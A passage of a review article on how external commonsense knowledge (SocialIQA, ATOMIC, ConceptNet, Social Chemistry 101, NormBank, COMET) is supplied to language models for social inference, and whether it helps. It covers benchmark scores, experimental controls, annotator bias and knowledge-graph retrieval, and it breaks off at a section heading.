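# External Commonsense Knowledge in AI Reasoning About People: How It Is Supplied and Whether It Helps

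## Unstated knowledge in judgements about people, and how to test its value

Commonsense knowledge is what most people in a community take for granted about everyday life and rarely say. A reader uses it to judge why someone acted, what they feel or what they will do next. Researchers call these judgements social inferences. Since at least 2019, they have tried to improve the social inferences of AI systems by writing commonsense knowledge down and giving it to the systems.

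Suppose Tracy accidentally presses up against Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. Why did it happen? Almost any adult would answer that Tracy was squeezing in. The scene does not mention a crowd, though, and getting from the words to the answer takes several things that the words leave out:

- a small elevator holds few people, and people in a full one touch;
- people get into elevators to reach another floor, and many would rather squeeze in than wait for the next one;
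- adults who are not close keep some distance from each other, so contact embarrasses both of them;
- an elevator is a public place where people end up side by side by chance.

The scene comes from a multiple-choice test that Sap, Rashkin and colleagues introduced in *SocialIQA* (2019). One of the wrong answers, that Tracy wanted to flirt with Austin, might be right if the scene took place on a dance floor.

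Only the first item on that list is a plain fact. It is the same in every country, and anyone can check it. The distance that strangers keep is a social norm, a shared expectation about how to behave. It differs between communities and doesn't apply on a rush-hour train. Motives are even less predictable, because people don't always act from the usual one. The setting is specific to each scene, and a reader often has to guess it. So a statement about norms or motives can be true in general but not apply to a particular case, which happens much less often with facts about elevators.

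Holding a norm is also different from applying it. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish inferring other people's mental states from reasoning about shared norms, and collect failures of both. Models that pass standard tests about beliefs still make mistakes when the story changes slightly, and models give contradictory moral judgements when the wording of a question changes slightly. Sakib (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Review of Commonsense Reasoning and Intent Detection*, describes a similar difficulty with speech. People state their intentions indirectly, so whether a question signals confusion, politeness or sarcasm depends on cues outside the sentence.

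### Stored and supplied knowledge

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions improve. Whatever that text conveyed about elevators and embarrassment is kept in the parameters as stored knowledge. But people seldom write down what everybody knows, so the training text under-represents this kind of knowledge. Sap and colleagues gave this as one reason why the models of 2019 struggled with social situations.

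Supplied knowledge comes from outside the model. The simplest way to supply it is through the prompt, the text that a person or program gives the model when using it. A prompt can contain a relevant statement ("people in a full elevator cannot avoid touching") or worked examples, which are sample questions with their right answers, placed before the real question. Fine-tuning is a heavier intervention that trains an already trained model further on a narrower task. It stores the supplied knowledge in the model's parameters, so only comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can show what was added.

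External knowledge is any information used in an inference that is not in the text, image or video being judged. It includes stored and supplied knowledge. *ZenGen* (2026) uses both. It trains social reasoning into the model and adds support when the model answers, arguing that norms, psychological background and the history of a relationship are hard to store reliably in parameters alone.

### SocialIQA

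Most experiments on supplying social knowledge need a test with agreed answers, and they have usually used SocialIQA. To build it, Sap and colleagues started from ATOMIC, a crowd-sourced collection of everyday events linked to their likely causes and effects. They paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to turn each event, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", into a complete sentence about a named person. Other workers expanded the sentence into a scene of one or two sentences, adapted a template-generated question, and wrote two correct answers.

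Wrong answers took more care, because people who write deliberately false answers tend to leave traces in the style. Some were written by hand, and others came from a method the researchers call question-switching, in which they showed workers the same scene with a different question and collected the correct answers to that. For example, "I have slippery hands" is a fair answer to what led Alex to spill the food, so it can serve as a wrong answer to what Alex will want to do next. Each finished item has one correct and two incorrect options. Three workers checked every item, five more checked the items meant for testing, and the researchers discarded any item without a majority. They also used a classifier based only on style to remove the easier test items.

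The result is 37,588 questions: 33,410 for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for the final test. The questions follow the nine kinds of inference in ATOMIC. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) describes six of these as concerning the person who acts and three as concerning the others present. Of the questions, 29% ask what people will want to do next, 21% ask how they will feel and only 12% ask why someone acted. A rise in the overall score can therefore be weak evidence of better reasoning about motives.

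Three new workers, answering 900 questions from each set, scored 86.9% on the development questions and 84.4% on the test questions. Random guessing gives 33.3%. The best model of 2019, Google's BERT-large, reached 64.5% after fine-tuning on the training questions. It also got 45.5% right on the development set without seeing the scene or the question, so the answer options still contained clues that a model trained on thousands of them could use.

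Many of BERT's errors do not look like missing knowledge. In one item Aubrey, though older and stronger, loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the question is how Alex feels. BERT chose a feeling that fits the loser, Aubrey. Supplying the statement that people feel ashamed after losing would not have corrected this error.

### How later models score

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They took each option separately and computed how probable the model found its words after the scene and question. With x for the scene and question, and y for an option of n tokens (words or word pieces), the score was

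score(y | x) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

and the option with the highest score counted as the model's answer. Gopher got 50.2% right with no worked examples, 55.3% with ten and 57.5% with 64. UNICORN, a much smaller model that its makers had trained further on six commonsense datasets, SocialIQA included, got 83%.

Much of the gap between those scores may come from the test format, rather than from social knowledge that the smaller model gained in training and the larger one lacked. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) scored 12 models both with each option judged in isolation, as above, and with all the options listed in the prompt. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 51% the first way and 73% the second, with no knowledge added. Gains from worked examples and fine-tuning are ambiguous in the same way, since both show a model what the task looks like along with whatever they teach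 about people. Li and colleagues themselves found that choices such as the prompt wording and scoring formula could move results on commonsense tests by up to 19 points.

The best models in Borchmann's comparison came within about five points of the human score. More recently, small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored 70–74% on SocialIQA questions in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models respond to other models' answers.

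| Model | Conditions | SocialIQA accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | fine-tuned on SocialIQA | 64.5% | Sap and colleagues, 2019 |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | no examples, options judged separately | 50.2% | Li and colleagues, 2022 |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 64 examples, options judged separately | 57.5% | Li and colleagues, 2022 |
| Llama 3 70B | options judged separately | 51.2% | Borchmann, 2024 |
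| Llama 3 70B | all options in the prompt | 72.9% | Borchmann, 2024 |
| Small Qwen2.5 models | all options in the prompt | 70–74% | Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025 |
| People | three workers per question | 84–87% | Sap and colleagues, 2019 |

SocialIQA is still in use. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) uses it as one of the checks on a newly trained model, and Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) include it among the 38 tasks on which they test 12 recent models in *Beyond Confidence*. But scores on it for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, and other tests give a better idea of how those models perform. *NICE* (2026) measures how closely a ranking of responses matches that of experts. Models averaged 0.751 and human participants 0.704. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest at 0.788, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *ZenGen* has 3,481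 questions on mental states, interaction and norms, and the best of 20 models answered 72% of them correctly. So strong models can match or beat an ordinary person at some social judgements but still get many questions wrong when the questions are written to be hard.

The remaining room for improvement on SocialIQA is unclear because some of its official answers are doubtful. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had new participants rate each option for 30 sampled items on a slider. The participants agreed with the official answer in only 68% of 180 trials. The sample is small, and people scored 87% in a different format, so the true ceiling probably lies between the two figures. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) collects SocialIQA items where the option that people rate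 most plausible is not the official answer. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) audited the test and found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. The elevator item is also flawed, because the scene describes the contact as an accident but the question asks for Tracy's reason.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 openly available models on four commonsense tests and on repaired versions of them, including a SocialIQA cut from about 2,000 questions to 1,300 by removing bad items. The models ranked in mostly the same order on the repaired versions, and the repaired scores predicted performance on other tasks no better than the originals. Commonsense scores helped predict which models would do well on questions about false beliefs and on judging whether short stories of physical events were plausible,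 but they were poor predictors for sarcasm and for one test of emotional and social interpretation. A gain on SocialIQA therefore may not carry over to other tests of reasoning about people.

### Four conditions

If a model's score on a set of questions rises from 70% to 74% after a researcher adds some knowledge, the gain could come from the knowledge, the longer prompt or an incidental change of format. Separating these causes takes up to four versions of the experiment, all with the same model, questions and scoring.

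In the no-knowledge condition, the model gets only the scene and the question. In the random-knowledge condition, it also gets an unrelated statement of the usual length and form, such as that people water plants to keep them alive. In the retrieved-knowledge condition, a program searches a collection for statements that seem to fit the scene, and might return one saying that people take an elevator to get to another floor. In the oracle condition, the experimenter supplies the exact knowledge required to answer the question, here that people in a full elevator cannot avoid pressing against each other.

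| Pair | What differs | What a gap between them measures |
|---|---|---|
| None and random | extra text with no useful content | the effect of the added material as such, including distraction |
| Random and retrieved | relevance of the content | what the content itself contributes |
| Retrieved and oracle | quality of the selection | what a better search or a better collection could still gain |
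| None and retrieved | everything at once | the net effect a user would see |
| None and oracle | the needed fact or norm, plus extra text | roughly the most that knowledge could do for this model |
| Random and oracle | content alone, at its best | the value of the right knowledge, with the extra text cancelled out |

Published experiments most often compare no knowledge with retrieved knowledge, but this comparison is the hardest to interpret on its own. If random statements help as much as retrieved ones, the improvement did not come from the content of the retrieved statements. If the oracle condition barely beats no knowledge, either the model already held the fact or it was failing for some other reason, as BERT was when it mixed up Aubrey and Alex, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

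The controls are easy to get wrong. A random statement has to match the retrieved one in length and style, or the comparison measures those differences. An oracle statement has to give the background without giving away the answer. "Tracy was trying to fit into the elevator" would push any model close to 100% without testing whether it can reason from a norm to a case. The choice of test matters too. SocialIQA's scenes are based on ATOMIC events and its questions on ATOMIC's kinds of inference, so it favours a model that receives ATOMIC as its added knowledge. Sap and colleagues kept scenes from the same event within one part of the data, but the subject matter still matches.

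A control can also show how much a model's answers depend on the situation described in the question. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) ran one on HellaSwag, a popular test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. When the scene was deleted or replaced with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. A test like that can't be expected to show the full value of knowledge about the scene. SocialIQA does better for models that have not trained on it. Gopher scored 36.3%, close to guessing, when it was given only the answer options.

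The same problem arises in systems that bundle several kinds of support. When answering, *ZenGen* uses reasoning procedures, a running record of what each character believes, stored experience and a search for social and normative knowledge. With all of these switched on, results improved in 14 of 15 pairings of model and test. This is good evidence that the bundle helps, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from the norms. Based on an analysis of each component, the developers attribute the gains to switching on different supports for different questions rather than filling the prompt with everything available.

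### Answers fixed and answers broken

Added knowledge does two things to a score. It corrects some answers that were wrong, and it spoils some that were right. Let a be the accuracy without the knowledge, f the share of wrong answers that the knowledge fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Out of every 100 questions, 100(1 − a) were wrong and a fraction f of those turn right; 100a were right and a fraction b of those turn wrong. Hence

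change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab.

If f = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the knowledge fixes one wrong answer in five and breaks one right answer in twenty. A model that starts at 60% gains 0.40 × 0.20 = 8 points and loses 0.60 × 0.05 = 3, for a net gain of 5 points. A model that starts at 90% gains 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 points and loses 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5, for a net loss of 2.5 points. The same knowledge helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one because the stronger model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. The gains and losses cancel when the starting accuracy a equals f / (f + b), which here is 80%.

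This example holds f and b constant for illustration, but in practice both change with the model. A stronger model may be better at ignoring a useless statement, which lowers b. Its remaining errors may be on hard questions, or on questions whose official answer is doubtful, and either would lower f. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

Song, Pala and colleagues apply the same accounting to a different addition, the answers of other models. Their "utility" is f and their "resistance" is 1 − b. The peers' answers mixed right and deliberately wrong ones, and every model tested lost more than it gained. Models with 3 billion parameters lost on average 6% of their original accuracy, and models with 14 billion, which started out better, lost 12%. The researchers attribute the larger loss partly to the 14-billion models having more right answers to lose and partly to a stronger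 tendency to accept their peers' answers. Because the wrong answers were planted, the size of these losses does not carry over to background knowledge, but the experiment shows that b need not shrink as models improve.

The formula also shows how a net change can hide changes in individual answers. In the example above, the score stays the same at a = 0.80, yet 8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. If an experiment's only reported result is "no effect", readers cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the knowledge completely. Reporting f and b separately makes the difference visible. It also suggests adding knowledge only where the model is likely to be wrong, which keeps most of the gain and avoids much of the loss.

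Even f needs a baseline, because a positive f doesn't prove that the knowledge was useful. Suppose the added text is worthless and only makes the model pick at random on some share r of three-option questions. The model will then fix r/3 of its wrong answers and break 2r/3 of its right ones. The random-knowledge condition provides the baseline by showing how large f and b are when the content cannot matter.

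Small test sets also make gains harder to detect. On SocialIQA's 1,954 development questions, the 5-point gain in the example has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it is easy to distinguish from noise. On 200 questions, which is more than most of the social and pragmatic tests in Gevers and Daelemans contain, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and the same gain would be barely distinguishable from noise.

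## Crowd-sourced knowledge about events, motives and norms

Much of the knowledge supplied in experiments like these comes from a few large collections, and ordinary people wrote most of what those collections hold about human behaviour. Extracting it from existing text would have been far cheaper, but text leaves out much of what everybody knows. Extraction can also lower quality, as it did in TransOMCS, a set of 18 million statements that a program extracted from Wikipedia, Yelp, Reddit and other sites. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, had crowd workers check 3,000 random entries from TransOMCS, and the workers accepted 42%. In the same check, they accepted between 88% and 91% of entries from three collections that people had mostly written.

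### ConceptNet

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph that stores facts as triples. Each triple links two short phrases by a relation, as in (dog, HasA, tail). ConceptNet first appeared in 2004 as a structured version of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered everyday facts from the public. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version that also draws on dictionaries, older knowledge bases and online games that get players to state common knowledge. This version has over 21 million links between 8 million words and phrases, and uses 36 relations.

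Very few of those links help with a question about a person. Wiktionary supplied 18.1 million of them, mostly about words themselves, such as synonyms, translations and inflected forms. ConceptNet does have relations for motives and consequences, such as MotivatedByGoal and CausesDesire, but Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) found in *ATOMIC* that such inferential relations make up only about 1% of ConceptNet's triples. ConceptNet also usually keeps one entry for a word with several meanings, so "lead" covers both the metal and the verb. This makes words simple to look up, but a program can easily retrieve a fact about the wrong meaning.

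### ATOMIC

Sap and colleagues made ATOMIC to cover the causes and effects of people's actions, which ConceptNet mostly lacks. They began with 24,313 common event phrases from stories, books and a list of idioms. They replaced names with PersonX and PersonY and unusual details with a blank, so "drinks dark roast in the morning" became "drinks ___ in the morning". When an event mentioned more than one person, three workers decided who was who, because breaking one's own arm has very different consequences from breaking someone else's.

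Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then answered questions about each event in their own words, such as what PersonX needs to do beforehand, what PersonX will want next, and whether the event affects anyone else and, if so, what they will want. Up to three workers answered each question, each giving up to four answers. The researchers chose free text over a fixed menu because a menu takes time to learn and would have limited what workers could record. The answers yielded 877,108 triples in nine relation types.

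The entries below show all nine relations for one event, "PersonX puts PersonX's trust in PersonY". They appear in Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), *COMET*. In the relation names, "x" stands for the person who acts and "o" for the others.

| Relation | Question | Example entries |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did X do it? | to be trusting; to be friends |
| xNeed | What did X need to do first? | get to know Y; hear good things about Y |
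| xAttr | How would one describe X? | faithful; hopeful |
| xReact | How does X feel? | safe, not alone; understood |
| xWant | What does X want to do next? | rely on Y; go into business with Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X? | gets relieved; is betrayed |
| oReact | How do the others feel? | trusted; honored |
| oWant | What do the others want to do next? | help X; work with X |
| oEffect | What happens to the others? | is believed; gains X's loyalty |

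In ATOMIC, a person X who trusts someone may be relieved or betrayed. Both are reasonable annotations, but a triple has no field for the circumstances that would make one more likely. ATOMIC is therefore best read as a list of possibilities. If a model receives "is betrayed" as background knowledge for a story about a happy business partnership, the inference is wrong for that story, even though it is true in general.

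To check quality, the researchers asked other workers whether entries were valid. The workers accepted 86.2% overall, including 95% of entries about how the acting person feels and 91% of those about intent, but only 78% of descriptions of the person's character. ATOMIC overlapped little with ConceptNet. For any one relation, at most 7% of its triples had a counterpart in ConceptNet, and only a quarter of its events appeared there at all.

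### ATOMIC 2020

Hwang and colleagues enlarged ATOMIC to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. They kept the nine social relations and added 34,000 triples to them. They also took 172,000 triples from ConceptNet's 3.4 million English candidates, after removing dictionary material and anything with a low confidence weight. Most of the rest came from new crowd-sourcing about hindrances and the uses of objects.

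The more than 100,000 hindrances matter most for judging people. They record what might stop someone from doing what they want, such as being allergic to cats when they want to adopt one. This helps answer why a person did *not* act, a question the original nine relations barely address.

About 924,000 of the triples, or 69%, belong to the nine social relations. Of these relations, motives have some of the fewest entries, with 72,677 under xIntent, half as many as there are descriptions of character. This is partly because many events, such as "PersonX gets sick", are not intentional.

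To check quality, three workers from a pool of 173 who had passed a paid test judged each triple, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.3% of triples from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% from ATOMIC and 88.6% from the commonsense part of ConceptNet. The difference between the two versions of ATOMIC was not statistically significant. A triple passed if the workers rated it true "always/often" or "sometimes/likely", so the acceptance rate measures how many entries they judged true at least sometimes, not how often each entry holds.

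### Rules of thumb and situational norms

ATOMIC describes what people do and feel, but not whether others would approve. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collects those judgements. Its 104,000 one-line situations come from a Reddit forum for confessions, another where people ask whether they behaved badly, the headlines of the advice column Dear Abby, and a set of very short everyday stories. Workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, one to five for each situation, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, make sense without the situation, and be neither too vague ("It's rude to be cheap") nor too specific. A typical rule is "It's rude to run the blender at 5am."

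Workers then labelled the rules and the actions in them on 12 dimensions. The labels record which character the rule is meant for, whether the action is legal, how much pressure the worker's culture puts on people to do or avoid it, and what share of people would probably agree with the rule. New workers had to pass a paid quiz, and the researchers reviewed their first rules before letting them continue.

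Rules about the same situation often support different judgements. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. Two of these are about the narrator and two are about the friend, so anyone using them to judge the narrator still has to weigh them. In other situations, the rules support only one side. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which used the rules to explain why individual Reddit users judged a situation as they did, found this in most situations with few rules. It added opposing rules by replacing the judgement words with their opposites, but this provides no evidence that anyone holds the new rules.

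A rule of thumb also leaves out its exceptions. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collected them by reversing the procedure. Workers received a setting and a behaviour, then described the circumstances in which that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but unexpected of a barista on shift. Conditions can also interact. It is generally fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working.

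NormBank covers 129 settings, including the elevator. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3 to list likely roles and behaviours for each setting. Workers supplied the conditions, mostly from menus covering a person's role, age and other attributes, what else the person is doing, and the surroundings. For example, an entry might list smoking a cigar in a limousine as okay if the smoker is an adult, no young child is present, nobody minds smoke and the limousine's rules allow it. NormBank has 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

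NormBank was harder to get right than ATOMIC. The researchers trained the workers, paid them a median of $30 an hour, gave them written feedback on 2,502 trial tasks and audited the results. Even so, when other people rated a sample, they found the conditions mutually consistent in 82.5% of cases but the whole entry correct in only 55%. Some of the gap must come from the difficulty of the task, since people can disagree about each added condition.

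The researchers also tested whether the norms help a model with social questions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on NormBank before fine-tuning it on SocialIQA, and its accuracy rose from 59.9% to 64.2%. But fine-tuning first on CosmosQA, a general reading test about everyday situations, gave 64.1%. Knowledge of norms is therefore at most part of the explanation for the gain, and almost any related training might have helped as much.

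| Collection | What people wrote | Size | Raters' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet 5.5 (2016) | facts about words and things | 21 million links | 88.6% accepted (commonsense part, later version) |
| ATOMIC (2018) | causes and effects of events | 877,000 triples | 86–89% accepted |
| ATOMIC 2020 | the same, plus objects and hindrances | 1.33 million triples | 91.3% accepted |
| Social Chemistry 101 (2020) | rules of thumb about conduct | 292,000 rules | no overall rating |
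| NormBank (2023) | norms with their conditions | 155,000 norms | 55% fully correct |

### COMET: from stored triples to new ones

Most events in most stories will be missing from any collection, however large. Bosselut and colleagues therefore trained a language model, COMET, on the triples so that it could generate new ones. Such a system is called a knowledge model.

COMET starts as an ordinary language model, in this case OpenAI's first GPT. Its makers added a new symbol to its vocabulary for each ATOMIC relation. They then turned every triple into a sequence: the words of the event, the symbol for the relation, and the words of the second phrase. For example, "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent lead to "to buy clothes". During training, the model reads the event and the relation and has to predict the second phrase one word at a time. The quantity that training reduces is

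L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs only over the words of the second phrase and each probability depends on everything before that word. In the mall example,

L = −[log P("to") + log P("buy") + log P("clothes")].

Suppose the model at first gives these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so L is about 4.6 using natural logarithms. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the product, which lowers L, and repeats this over 710,000 triples. L does not count the words of the event, so the model is trained to predict what goes with an event rather than which events occur.

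Once COMET is trained, a user enters an event that was not in the training data and picks a relation, and the model writes a second phrase. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, gives one answer, and a wider search gives several. COMET can also handle plain sentences such as "Eric wants to see a movie", with a name in place of PersonX.

Workers judged COMET's single best answers valid 77.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for what people had written about the same events. The gap was small for motives (90% against 91%) and feelings (92% against 95%) but large for what happens to the person as a result (53% against 84%). When the model had to produce ten answers per question, the average fell to 56%. This figure is partly unfair because the right answer is often that nobody else was affected, and the model can give "none" only once in ten tries. When COMET was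 trained on ConceptNet instead, 91.7% of its answers were accepted, but some of those were simplified copies of training entries. For example, "a doctor can save life" was new only because the training data had "save person life".

Its mistakes can come from a single word. For "X spoils somebody rotten", COMET gave X's intention as "to be mean".

Hwang and colleagues repeated the exercise with ATOMIC 2020 and several starting models, and compared them with a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 got no extra training, only a few example triples in its prompt. The raters judged 5,000 completions per model, for events or objects that were not in the training triples.

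| Who completed the triple | Parameters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no training on triples | 1.5 billion | 36.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on ATOMIC 2020 | 1.5 billion | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt | 175 billion | 73.0% |
| BART, trained on ATOMIC 2020 | about 0.4 billion | 84.5% |

The model with the best score was over 400 times smaller than GPT-3. Hwang and colleagues took this as evidence that carefully collected knowledge remains valuable however large models become. Their result is solid for 2020, but the forecast has not held up well. In the NormBank study three years later, models had to write the conditions under which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. A newer version of GPT-3, again given only a few examples in the prompt, wrote situations that raters judged correct 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the best model trained on NormBank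 and 55% for the human entries. Ziems and colleagues noted that GPT-3 tended towards more typical situations, which are easier to get right, so it wasn't necessarily the better source of unusual norms. Even so, I would not expect the 2020 ranking to hold if the comparison were rerun with 2026 models.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that training on triples may teach a model less about people than about how to put what it has already learned into the required form. GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate doubled after it trained on triples, but the test events were not among them, so it must have learned about those events earlier, from ordinary text. The original COMET results fit this explanation. With only 10% of the triples, the model still wrote coherent and mostly new answers, while a version that had not been trained on ordinary text needed all of the triples to do about as well on the automatic scores.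 An experiment that adds COMET's output to another model's input therefore supplies a mixture of what crowd workers wrote and what a small language model learned from its original training text.

Researchers soon used COMET for purposes its makers had not planned, including story plots, therapy chatbots and sarcastic comments. VisualCOMET applied the idea to still images.

### When one sentence is too little

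COMET processes one event at a time, so it tends to get motives wrong when they depend on earlier events. Given only the sentence "Ella walked around the property," it generates a sensible motive, that she wanted to admire the view. But the preceding sentence is "The water bill at Ella's house had been high," and most readers who saw both would say she was looking for a leak.

Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory*, trained a model, PARA-COMET, that reads the whole story. Nobody had a large set of inferences written for whole stories, and collecting one would have been expensive, so they built a rough substitute from 98,000 five-sentence stories:

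1. For each sentence, they gathered candidate inferences, either by running COMET on it or by finding ATOMIC events with similar wording.
2. They inserted each candidate into the story and had a language model compute how probable the resulting text was. For inferences about causes they used the story up to that sentence, and for effects the whole story.
3. They kept the five best-fitting candidates for each sentence and type of inference.
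4. They trained a new model on the result. Its input is the full story, a marker for the sentence in question and a marker for the relation, and its output is the inference.

One version also had a memory of the inferences it had already made about a story, and it used the most relevant one when making the next.

Raters who saw the full story judged 77% of the best version's inferences plausible or true, against 64% for COMET. The gap was wider on excerpts from personal blogs, which the model had not trained on, at 70% against 48%. Reading the whole passage clearly helped. The evidence that the memory helped is weaker. The memory raised the share of acceptable inferences from 74% to 77% in one version and lowered it from 68% to 67% in another. Both changes are too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of 336 inferences.

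The training data were also poor. Gabriel and colleagues asked people to check a sample of the inferences that had passed the filter, and only 34% were relevant to the story. That may be why the model still contradicted the story in over 40% of cases on an automatic test. Current large language models take in whole passages, so they do not share COMET's limitation. But the limitation returns whenever a system looks up background knowledge sentence by sentence and gives it to a stronger model.

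### Whose common sense

All these ratings come from a narrow group. Forbes and colleagues reported that 89% of their 137 workers were white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. The 292,000 rules average over 2,000 per worker. NormBank's workers were English speakers living in the United States in 2022. Gabriel and colleagues also restricted their checks to workers in the United States, and cited a 2016 survey showing that Mechanical Turk workers are far from representative of the population.

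This may matter little for "a person who is punched feels pain", but it does matter for norms that vary, such as Forbes and colleagues' example of whether to kiss an acquaintance on the cheek. When 50 of their workers labelled the same 400 rules, women, city dwellers and people from Democratic-voting states expected slightly more agreement with the rules than other workers did.

In principle, NormBank accounts for culture by letting workers attach any of 195 countries to a norm. But an American worker who fills in "Cambodia" is recording an American's idea of Cambodia, unless they happen to know the country. Ziems and colleagues describe one annotator who seemed to know the Cambodian custom of honouring ancestors at New Year and marked it as normal, while another who did not know it marked it as unexpected. Majority voting, the usual quality check, lets two people who have never heard of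 a custom outvote one who practises it, so it can remove the entries that an outsider most needs.

ConceptNet is the only one of the five that covers many languages, and 83 of them have at least 10,000 entries each. Most of that breadth comes from Wiktionary, a dictionary that translates words such as "cold" into Czech but doesn't describe how Czechs treat their guests.

Even within one country, people agree less than the phrase "common sense" suggests. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Hwang and colleagues' check of triples, it was 0.46. In Gabriel and colleagues' check of whether inferences were relevant to a story, it was 0.34. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear wording and some from real differences of opinion, but kappa doesn't distinguish between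 them.

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense*, studied this disagreement by having 2,046 people rate 4,407 claims. They counted a claim as common sense to the extent that people agreed on it and knew that others agreed. Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world scored highest, which fits the difference between the fact that a small elevator holds few people and the norm about how far apart strangers should stand. Collective common sense was rare, in that no large share of the people all accepted the same large set of claims. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Commonsense Intelligence in Large Language Models with Large-Scale Human Judgments*, gave language models the same kind of survey. Most of the models scored below the median person, and smaller open models did better than larger commercial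 ones.

None of the five collections measures whether most people take an entry for granted. One worker writes an entry and a few others judge whether it is plausible, which is a much weaker test. Social Chemistry 101 comes closest, with a label for the share of people who would agree, but that label is one worker's guess.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

New rounds of crowd-sourcing for these collections seem rare. Workers wrote NormBank's entries in 2022, and most of ATOMIC's entries date from 2018 or earlier. Extensions tend to add other material instead of more human answers. MMCOMET, for example, attaches images to ATOMIC 2020.

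The collections are still in circulation, but there is little evidence of direct use. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of second-order social reasoning in language models, cites Social Chemistry 101, so researchers still know of it, but the citation doesn't show that they still supply it to models. ATOMIC's most visible role now is probably indirect, since developers tested new models in 2026 on SocialIQA, whose questions were derived from ATOMIC events. The test therefore shares any gaps in what American crowd workers thought to write down in 2018. It is unknown how quickly such entries go out of date. Ziems and colleagues say that they have no data on this for NormBank, and nobody seems to have asked the same questions again.

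## Connecting a knowledge graph to a language model

A question about a person usually needs one or two triples, out of more than a million in ATOMIC 2020. A system that uses a knowledge graph therefore has to find those triples and put them in a form that a language model can read. Yan, Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Contextualized Knowledge Structures for Commonsense Reasoning*, describe the usual design. One component turns the question and a candidate answer into a list of numbers s, another turns the selected triples into a list of numbers g, and a small scoring network reads both:

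score(question, answer) = f([s, g]).

The system repeats this for each answer option and picks the one with the highest score.

The most useful test of this design for social questions is by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Commonsense Knowledge Graph in Pretrained Models for Social Commonsense Tasks*. They connected ConceptNet and ATOMIC to RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, and measured the effect on SocialIQA.

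### From a scene to thirty triples

One of their examples starts from the scene "Cameron decided to have a barbecue and gathered her friends together", with "like attending" as a candidate answer. With ConceptNet, the system works in six steps:

1. It picks keywords, keeping the nouns, verbs and adjectives of the scene, question and answer, reducing each to its dictionary form and dropping very common words. Here that leaves words such as "barbecue", "gather", "friend" and "attend".
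2. It looks up the ConceptNet entry for each keyword and collects every triple directly attached to it, such as (barbecue, HasContext, cooking).
3. It ranks the triples and keeps the top 30.
4. It converts each triple into a list of numbers.
5. It combines those numbers with RoBERTa's own representation of the text.
6. It scores the answer.

The ranking in step 3 multiplies two numbers, the weight that ConceptNet gives the triple and the rarity of the keyword. The usual measure of rarity is inverse document frequency,

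idf(w) = log(N / n_w),

where N is the number of texts and n_w the number that contain the word w. Suppose that "barbecue" appears in 5 scenes out of 1,000 and "friend" in 200. Their idf values are then 5.3 and 1.6, so a triple about friends needs over three times the weight to rank level with one about barbecues. This keeps common words from filling the list. But neither number depends on what the question asks. If the question is how Cameron's friends feel, the fact that barbecues involve cooking can still rank near the top.

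### Where word senses get lost

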